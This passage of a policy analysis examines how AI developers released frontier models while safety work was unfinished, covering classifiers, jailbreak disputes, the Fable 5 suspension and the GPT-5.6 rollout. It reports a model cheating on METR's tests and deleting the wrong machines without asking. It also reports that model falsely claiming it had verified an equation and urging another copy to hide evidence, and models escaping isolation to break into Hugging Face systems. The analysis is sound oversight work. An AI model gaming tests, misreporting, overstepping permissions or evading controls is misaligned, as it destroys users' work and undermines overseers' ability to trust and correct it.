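Those protections had two parts. To prevent misuse, Anthropic added classifiers that screened prompts and answers in real time and blocked a narrow class of weapons information. It also monitored for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards, and ran a bounty program that encouraged outsiders to attack the classifiers and report what they found. To prevent theft of the weights, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls. One required two people to authorise access. Another limited how fast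 data could leave the computers that held the weights. This works because the weights are so large that a thief would have to either copy them slowly or cause a conspicuous burst of traffic.

Anthropic described the decision as proactive, but its policy may have required it. By the company's own summary, a model needs the higher standard of safeguards if it has reached a capability threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below one.

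This is a sensible way to treat doubt, because the public was no less protected if Anthropic took its time evaluating Opus 4. A slow evaluation mainly meant that Anthropic paid for extra computing and that some customers had legitimate questions blocked, which gave the company a reason to settle the matter. Under accelerated approval for medicines, by contrast, patients are exposed to an unproven drug until the confirmatory trial ends.

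The arrangement works only if the safeguards would be strong enough even if the worse answer is true. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic therefore had to rule out the need for protections beyond ASL-3, which it said it had done, and have the safeguards ready. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it had begun preparing them even though its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them.

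Some of the protection was unfinished. Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data preliminary and expected people to find new jailbreaks. The safeguards targeted "universal" jailbreaks, which get dangerous answers to most questions in a field, and the company did not claim that they would stop narrower ones. In a summary of the safeguards, Anthropic also disclosed that it let some users use models without the classifiers' restrictions. Its evidence that the classifiers worked came from tests before they went into production. Anthropic had therefore postponed some proof about both the model and the safeguards, and only the delay in proof about the model was harmless.

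A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, criticized the decision and accused the company of having changed an earlier promise. A commenter asked whether Anthropic could break such a promise at all with a model that it was only treating as dangerous and had not found to be dangerous. A provisional classification allows this kind of argument, and a company could exploit that by never reaching a finding.

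Other developers soon took a similar approach. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) listed OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think alongside Opus 4 as models whose developers had applied safeguards because the models might have crossed a biological-risk threshold. Google therefore took this approach with Deep Think within months of the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

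### What an outsider could verify on release day

On 25 March, people outside Google could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeat some of the published benchmarks and see which requests it refused, but they could not verify whether Google had tested it for severe dangers, who else had tested it or what anyone had found. A week later a spokesperson gave an assurance, but outsiders could not tell from it whether the tests had gone well, gone badly or not finished.

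On 22 May, Anthropic's documents identified which danger was in doubt, which safeguards the company said it had applied and what it still had to determine. Readers could check a little of this by trying to get past the classifiers, but they had to trust Anthropic about the security controls, the monitoring and the finding that Opus 4 did not need an even higher level.

| Work | Gemini 2.5 Pro on release day | Claude Opus 4 on release day |
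|---|---|---|
| Tests | Google said it had tested the model, but the UK institute had not yet received it | Anthropic had tested for weapons-related capability and planned to continue |
| Report | None | Published with the release |
| Proof | No public argument that severe risks were acceptable | Open on whether the model needed ASL-3 |
| Protection | Ordinary safeguards, which later results suggested were enough under Google's rules | ASL-3 safeguards in use, some still being improved |

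Anthropic's documents described an open item precisely enough for someone to ask about it later, though they did not prove that Opus 4 was safe. The public could not follow up on Google's tests in the same way. NASA's review board had the same difficulty with spacecraft 012, because nobody knew how many open items it really had.

A model can be dangerous before release because staff can use it and others can steal it, which is a good argument for reporting before release day. This argument does not excuse publishing a report after the public has access to the model.

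### The EU's rule on late reports

In July 2025 the European Union published a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI. One chapter covers "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a company must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it places a model on the market. The report describes the model, the test results, the safeguards and the company's reasons for releasing the model.

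A company may submit the report up to 15 business days late if it meets two conditions. The AI Office must consider it to be acting in good faith, and the company must send an interim report "without delay". The interim report has to contain:

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
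- an account of how the company decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision
- any information the AI Office needs to understand how the model changes the wider risks from AI

The company can submit the full description of the test results, the safeguards and any outside evaluators' reports later, so the regulator may have the company's conclusion for up to three weeks without most of the evidence for it.

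The rule does not allow late testing. Under the Code, companies promise to put a model on the market only if they have used their evaluation results to determine that its risks are acceptable. They also promise to create the report before release, so on a strict reading the extension covers only handing it over, though a company that asks for three more weeks is probably still writing it. The Code still separates late reports from late tests more clearly than Google's public commitments did.

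The Code did not exist when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a public model card is a different document from a report to a regulator. If the Code's limit of 15 business days had applied from 25 March, it would have expired on 15 April, the day before the first card appeared. Google would also have had to give the AI Office a written justification at the start of that period.

The public might still have seen nothing on release day. Under the Code, companies publish only a summary of a Model Report, and only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information, and the Code sets no separate deadline for publication.

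No company appears to have announced using the extension. That is weak evidence that none has, because both the interim and the final report can go to the AI Office privately. The Office could not impose penalties in the Code's first year. Since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office has been able to demand information, fine a company up to 3 per cent of its global turnover or request that it withdraw a model. The Office still prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues.

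### What the companies have done since

Google now publishes its safety documents more promptly. In November 2025 it released a separate report on severe risks, the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, alongside the model's card. It released Gemini 4 Argon to the public on 13 October 2026, as Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The same day, Dragan and Popa (2026) described Google's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the same date for Argon's card. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated October, has sections on independent external testing and on whether the model might deliberately underperform in tests.

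The list of cards is less useful for checking the past because it shows when Google last updated each card. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated 27 June 2025, so someone who consulted only the list would not know about the dispute over March and April.

Publishing on time does not change who makes the decision. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk's commentary on the rules Google adopted in April 2026, welcomed several changes but found that the framework still relied on internal judgement, with limited accountability to anyone outside.

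Anthropic has continued to involve outside testers before release but has given them little time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing periods that companies and testers had disclosed. miclchen used an AI model for much of the research. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

| Anthropic model | Release | Time for government testers before release |
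|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK institute received it seven days before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute had eight days, its US counterpart a week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute had three working days, its US counterpart a week |

OpenAI, like Anthropic, sometimes gave outside testers little time. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026. But longer periods were possible, since METR had received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025.

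The short schedule affected the testing of Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, an AI evaluator with no connection to the space program, received its first version of the model 12 days before release. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic disclosed this in its safety document and released the model on schedule. The disclosure let outsiders see on release day that this assessment was missing, which is more than they could see with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it did not replace the assessment.

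## Claude Fable 5: released, withdrawn and restored with work still to do

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later, when the US government restricted who could use it. The company restored the model on 1 July with a fix for the weakness that had worried officials and promises about work still to be done.

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic considers the model better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, so it gave Mythos 5, the less restricted version, only to a small group of trusted organisations. It released Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers to detect risky requests and an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer them instead.

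Some of the work was openly unfinished at release. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had set the classifiers cautiously so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and Anthropic promised to reduce these mistakes as fast as it could. Postponing this kind of work is fairly safe, because a mistaken refusal inconveniences a customer and endangers hardly anyone.

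Anthropic also expected people to find jailbreaks. It aimed to make them narrow or hard to develop, then detect and block them in use, so its safety plan always relied on some work after release.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted organisations |
| 12 June | The government restricts both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
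| 26 June | The government lets a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the restrictions |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

### Why an order about foreigners took the model from everyone

The order was an export control. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence before it could supply either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever located, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so the order also covered foreign customers there and Anthropic's foreign employees.

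It took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company could be sure of complying only by turning off both models for all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The government could act this quickly because it used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

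The letter may not have been the government's first request. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cited a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly reports that the department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

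### The dispute over the danger

Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government feared that hostile users could do the same. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* presented the argument for intervening: Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards, so if people could easily get past them, Fable 5 might be too dangerous as well.

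Anthropic replied that the technique gave attackers nothing new. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model tested could produce the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, developers would have to stop releasing new models almost entirely.

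This is a good answer about what the Amazon researchers obtained, but a less complete one about what someone else might have obtained. A test on flaws that weak models can find doesn't show how the technique would perform on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no ability to find such flaws and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. But CNAS pointed out that, according to Anthropic's safety document, the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days, so officials had some reason to doubt that the safeguards would hold.

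The government's own evidence is not public. Kessler told the committee that the government had assessed the risks independently, and pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials had reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations of models. Anthropic later wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the repaired safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers thought that of the original safeguards, it is hard to see why the whole model had to be withdrawn, unless officials knew of something more serious than the published findings.

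### The repair

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the reported technique, and says it blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8. However, the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

The extra mistakes occur because Anthropic's classifiers block more than clearly harmful requests. They are also meant to block work such as writing exploits, which both attackers and professional testers do, and they block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group a safety margin, because someone who gets slightly past the classifiers should reach only the harmless work in it. The company had already made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it believed that the Amazon technique had got no further than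 the margin.

The 99 per cent figure applies to one known technique and doesn't predict how the safeguards will handle the next one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, offers broader evidence. In July, FAR.AI tested four companies' models to find out how much an attacker would have to spend to break their safeguards reliably. Breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, but the safeguards on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. The result was encouraging, but FAR.AI published it four weeks after the repair, so it doesn't show whether the original safeguards were good enough.

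By Anthropic's account, requests that the new classifier blocked went to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. If Anthropic was right, the classifier protected the public from very little. It did let the company show the government that it had fixed a specific fault.

Anthropic soon relaxed the underlying rule. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, any user may ask that model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text programmers write. It still blocks such searches in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to work from. One outside tester got Fable 5.1 to identify known vulnerabilities and sometimes to write inputs demonstrating them, and Anthropic's policy now permits both. Within two months of restoring Fable 5, the company was openly allowing much the same work that had led to the suspension. That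 may be the right policy, since defenders need to find flaws before they can fix them, but it makes the suspension look harder to justify.

### What the suspension cost customers

Customers lost access to Anthropic's best public model for almost 19 days, without warning. Anthropic said the model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Customers could still use Opus 4.8, and few can have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, so the damage was probably smaller than if the order had come months later. Those who used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait until after 1 July to get it back. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the financial cost.

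The ban also hurt people doing the defensive work that the government wanted to encourage. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected publicly that it was hampering legitimate research, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Organisations using Mythos 5 to secure important software lost access to it for two weeks or more. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release the model to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), and more than 100 US companies and federal agencies got it back. Foreign partners waited longer. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch".

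The repair caused its own problems after access returned. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer paddo (2026) described users who insisted in July that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. An outside benchmarking firm found that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8 and that Fable 5 itself had not changed. Anthropic later published a measure of this effect for Fable 5.1, which scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on a test of command-line work because the cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks.

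### A scale for judging jailbreaks

The quarrel in June was partly about how serious a jailbreak has to be before anyone should withdraw a model, and the industry had no agreed way to decide. On 30 June Anthropic said that it was drafting a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
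- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack the same technique helps with.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published what it called an early draft of a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. An assessor scores a jailbreak on each criterion and combines the scores into a level from 0, "informational", to 4, "critical". Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the result if they think the formula understates the danger, for instance because no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it.

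Capability gain matters most because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated level 0 without further scoring. Anthropic illustrated this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped someone discover the flaw then would have been serious, but one that only helped someone find it today would score zero because every scanner now detects it.

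The Amazon technique would probably have scored zero too, if Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same. Anthropic had therefore proposed a scale on which the incident behind the suspension would hardly count. The criterion is sensible, even if proposing it looks self-serving. CNAS had proposed a similar test four days earlier, based on how dangerous the unlocked material is and whether people could already get it elsewhere. The two proposals differed more on who should judge. CNAS wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and assess its severity, while Anthropic's draft let a company score jailbreaks of its own model.

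By December the scale was in use but not settled. In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed its own rating system. That system, still a proposal, also considers capability gains, scope and ease of use, and resembles the scores that security researchers give to ordinary software flaws. It may have grown out of Anthropic's draft, but the connection is unclear.

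### What happened to the other promises

Anthropic also said it was creating a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, with time to test both before release. It also promised to tell officials promptly about significant jailbreaks, set up teams for joint research, and provide a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing and research. The announcement set no deadlines for any of this.

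| Unfinished on 1 July | Public record by December 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shared severity scale | Draft published and in use at Anthropic, followed by an industry proposal | Partly done, possibly replaced |
| Round-the-clock watch on reports | A reporting channel opened, but nothing confirms the team | No public trace |
| Early government access | Nothing confirms it for the September model's cyber safeguards | No public trace |
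| Prompt warnings to officials | Any warnings would probably be private | No public trace |
| Joint research and computing power | No teams, projects or amounts announced | No public trace |
| Fewer mistaken refusals | Improved in September and probably again in November | Substantial progress, no stated end point |
| Wider access to Mythos | Organisations can apply for later versions | Done through successor models |

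The reporting channel is easier to verify than the team that was supposed to monitor it. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praised the channel as unusually transparent. Anyone can submit a cybersecurity jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can publish the finding after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. However, the company doesn't pay for reports, and the channel excludes jailbreaks related to biological or chemical weapons.

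Anthropic has also improved its monitoring of how people use its models. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation for signs of misuse after it responds. On Fable 5, the system flagged 94 per cent of the high-priority conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. According to the paper, it had revealed large-scale misuse since June that other methods had missed. Such a system can detect misuse that nobody reports, but it doesn't ensure that someone reads an urgent report that arrives overnight.

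Anthropic's promise of early government access is harder to assess. For Fable 5.1, it named three private organisations that had tested the cybersecurity safeguards, but no government body. Officials may have tested the model privately, or Anthropic may have decided that the promise did not apply because the model was not a big enough advance. The promise was also not entirely new, since an executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government access to models up to 30 days before release. Anthropic acknowledged that its commitments partly reflected existing work.

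The clearest improvement was in mistaken refusals. Fable 5.1 made fewer than Fable 5 had at launch, though still more than Claude Opus 5. In early tests of Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, the classifiers blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than for Fable 5.1, and about 60 per cent fewer in cybersecurity, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Fewer blocks could mean that more dangerous requests are getting through, but Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before. If so, most of the drop came from harmless requests.

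Access to Mythos 5, the less restricted model, widened more slowly. Anthropic had hoped to expand it soon after launch, but in September its program for vetted cybersecurity users still did not include Mythos 5.1. By November, organisations could apply to use Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

A lack of public evidence doesn't mean that Anthropic broke its June promises, especially where the work involves national security. But the company could have documented them as it did another safety goal. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February 2026, of building an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its public bounty program combined. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, had a target date of 1 January 2027 and named the report that would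 show whether the company had succeeded. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October.

### Whether the government could enforce them

Lutnick's letter of 30 June turned some of the promises into something closer to conditions. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, which cites a copy seen by Reuters, the department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to do three things:

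- detect and address security risks proactively
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if the company failed to meet its commitments. On paper, those commitments are therefore conditions that apply after release.

The threat was credible because the department had just carried it out. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to cooperate. Bove noted that it was preparing to go public, and that investors would worry about a government that could turn off the company's models at will.

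But the reported terms are too vague to enforce consistently. Anthropic could claim to be detecting risks "proactively" with almost any monitoring system, and the reported terms set no date or measure of success. A European drug company with a conditional authorisation has a published list of studies and deadlines, so patients and doctors can see whether it is late. Anthropic's terms are in a private letter that the public knows through the press. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected to this way of making policy and said rules should be transparent and apply equally to everyone.

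Lutnick also reserved the right to act if circumstances changed. The government had a strong power to withdraw the model, but it had not tied that power closely to the unfinished work. Anthropic could lose its permission even if it kept every commitment, or neglect one without consequence if officials didn't mind. The reported terms don't include the severity scale, the round-the-clock team or the computing power. These are best regarded as promises, although officials could probably have cited a failure to deliver them as a lack of cooperation.

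The power may also be less effective next time. An export control cut off Americans' access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. A company with such checks could obey a similar order and keep serving Americans, including any who wanted to misuse the model.

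Anthropic has moved some of the safety work for its next frontier model ahead of the release. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company announced a six-week delay on 30 November to develop stronger protections. Amodei said he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. This condition applies before release, but Anthropic set it and will decide whether it has met it.

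## GPT-5.6: restricted access until testing was done

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's Fable 5 was still suspended, and this time the US government stepped in before the release. At the government's request, OpenAI gave the model first to a small group of partners, on 26 June 2026, and then to the public on 9 July. Outside testers had been attacking the safeguards since early June and continued during those 13 days. Before the general release, OpenAI worked to fix the weaknesses they reported, but one of the main testers expected to find more.

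### The request and the preview

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models. Sol is the most capable, Terra is cheaper and Luna is the fastest. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

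It was a request, but OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's model offline. The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that a limited preview was the best path to a wide release as soon as possible. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks.

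It is unclear how much control the government had over the list of partners. OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were taking part. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had to clear each customer first, which would amount to a veto.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 June | Four private testing organisations begin attacking the safeguards |
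| 26 June | The preview opens to selected partners, and METR reports on its tests |
| 7 July | OpenAI widens the preview to other countries and announces the release date |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases all three models to the public |

The reports also differ on who approved the general release. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, wrote that the White House had cleared it after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives. Politis, in *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*, wrote that the Commerce Department had approved it. Both cited Axios. The government does not appear to have published its test results or the standard that GPT-5.6 had to meet.

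OpenAI itself approved the model in two steps. In its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the safety document for the preview, it judged its safeguards sufficient "for the preview period". In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, it judged them sufficient for general availability. The first signature on the Apollo certificate similarly allowed NASA to move the spacecraft but not to fly it.

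### What was unresolved at each step

| Issue | At the preview, 26 June | At general release, 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks | OpenAI had blocked the best one from its own automated search | The UK AI Security Institute had found others and expected more |
| Share of risky cybersecurity cases that the monitoring system caught in a hard test | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Cheating on METR's software tasks | METR could not measure the model's ability reliably | No new measurement |
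| Actions beyond what users asked for | More common than with GPT-5.5 | Still more common, with research under way for future models |
| Mistaken blocking of harmless requests | The preview was partly meant to reveal it | OpenAI promised further reductions |

OpenAI concentrated on universal jailbreaks because it reasoned that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model, so an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each one would find the work slow and expensive. The company used more than 700,000 processor-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. With the best one it found, an attacker could at first get past all the safeguards and complete 10 per cent of a set of cybersecurity tasks, a figure that fell to zero after repairs.

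The UK institute had more success. OpenAI reported that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks such as developing exploits, which OpenAI had assumed would be difficult to achieve. The institute could see the safeguards' exact rules and part of their internal reasoning, so a real attacker would probably need longer, and FAR.AI's attacks that month failed against Sol. OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the particular jailbreaks the institute reported, but it released the model knowing that a government tester had repeatedly broken the kind of protection OpenAI considered most important.

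These jailbreaks mattered because the model was good at cyberattacks. In one of the institute's simulations, Sol completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The simulated network was smaller and simpler than a real company's and had no active defences. OpenAI rated Sol below its "Critical" level, partly because it could not build a complete working attack on well-defended software such as the Chromium and Firefox browsers.

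### METR's finding on cheating

Sol cheated on METR's tests more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. The tests consist of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses the results to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

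The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these figures reliable. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion is plausible, but METR's main test did little to support it.

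OpenAI saw related behaviour when its own staff used the model. One user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). Sol could not find them, so it deleted data on three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work. In another case it wrote that it had verified an equation when it had not. OpenAI said such cases were rare in absolute terms and suspected that they came partly from training the model to be more persistent. The UK institute, however, saw attempted cheating in 12 per cent of its cybersecurity samples, slightly less than the 15 per cent for GPT-5.5.

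METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved. If OpenAI's monitoring could catch cheating and report it, the company would probably also notice something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. But a later model might learn to hide its misbehaviour, and then OpenAI would record fewer incidents and the model would look safer. The incidents OpenAI shared already included attempts to tell another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR thought an ordinary test before release could not rule out hidden misbehaviour, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

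OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's report. METR said the teams' review did not change its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Finding faults before or after the public has access

Anthropic had also tested Fable 5 before releasing it, but the government acted on its concerns about that model three days after the public got access. It acted on its concerns about GPT-5.6 before the public release. A serious finding in late June could have delayed OpenAI's release, but no public customer would have lost a tool they were already using. The public also could not use any jailbreak that testers found in that period, because it did not yet have access to the model.

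Testing before release also changes the developer's incentives. During the preview, OpenAI could not sell GPT-5.6 widely until it had satisfied the government, so it had a commercial reason to finish the testing quickly. After a release, a company earns money whether or not it has finished, as drug companies do while their confirmatory trials run late.

The preview made people defending computer networks wait unless they were among the partners. Trusted partners are also a poor sample of the people who will misuse a model. They can tell a developer that a classifier keeps blocking ordinary programming, which OpenAI listed among the things it wanted to learn. But finding jailbreaks takes people who are trying to break the safeguards. OpenAI could have hired them without a preview, and the private testers started more than three weeks before the preview did.

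Restricted access also ended before all the testing was done. OpenAI said on 9 July that it would continue automated and outside testing while the public used the model. On 3 August, it added results from a stronger automated attacker to its safety document. That month it also published its first dedicated tests of how its models behave with users under 18, in an update to GPT-5.6. The earlier document had described extra protections for teenagers but contained no dedicated evaluation of them.

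### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its general approach iterative deployment, which it describes as "starting conservatively and improving based on what we learn from real-world use". Its documents do not set out a formal argument, but the case has three premises:

1. Some faults appear only when people use a model for real work.
2. Gradual exposure limits the harm that those faults can do.
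3. The developer learns from the faults and applies the lessons quickly.

If all three are true, holding a model back until every item is closed could be a mistake, because the developer would never find some of the faults it was waiting to fix.

The premise that faults appear only in real use is true of rare faults. A small group of partners will probably never see a fault that occurs once in a million conversations. OpenAI also pointed out that no evaluation can represent every product setting, multi-step attack or real task.

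But a company can learn from real use before it releases a model to the public. OpenAI's staff encountered the deleted machines before the release. The company also took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write the last reply in each, and counted how often the new replies broke its rules. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, the estimates for prohibited content were typically within a factor of about 1.2 of the real rates. This lets a company learn from real conversations without exposing anyone to the new model. It reduces the need for public use but can't replace it, because people will try some things only once they have a stronger model.

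The strongest objection is that users become testers. Customers pay for the product and suffer its faults, often without realising that the developer is still looking for them. OpenAI advised people to supervise GPT-5.6 when it worked as a coding agent, especially on long tasks, which leaves part of the safety work to the customer. A defender could reply that users also benefit from the model, that OpenAI published the warning, and that people accept some faults in any new software. The reply is fair if the user has read the warning and the worst outcome is lost work. It fails if someone uses a jailbroken model to attack a hospital's network, because the hospital never agreed to take part in the testing.

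Limiting a model to fewer users generally reduces accidents. Deliberate misuse depends less on how many users there are than on who they are, since one capable attacker could do severe damage. Vetting the partners therefore probably limited misuse more than keeping the group small did.

Models can also cause harm before anyone outside the company has access to them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested models' hacking abilities internally with reduced safeguards, while the models were at the earliest stage of a gradual release. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to target it.

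A stage is useful only if it lasts long enough for people to find and fix faults, and a company that fears losing customers to competitors has a reason to cut it short. On the first day of the preview, before it could know what the preview would reveal, OpenAI said that it planned a general release within weeks. Five days later, Anthropic, its main competitor, put Fable 5 back on the market while OpenAI's own best model was still restricted. There is no evidence that this changed the release date, but it did put OpenAI under pressure. OpenAI itself argues that a company holding back alone can fall behind, according to an AI-assisted summary by ai-today.org, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

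One reply is that competition does not always override safety. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published in August, linked stronger safeguards to a change in the pace of development after the Hugging Face incident. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring added about 20 per cent to computing costs. A better reply is that someone other than the developer can set the deadline, as the government did for GPT-5.6. OpenAI now wants common rules that would apply to its competitors too. Anyone who gives either reply concedes that a developer's own timetable is weak protection.

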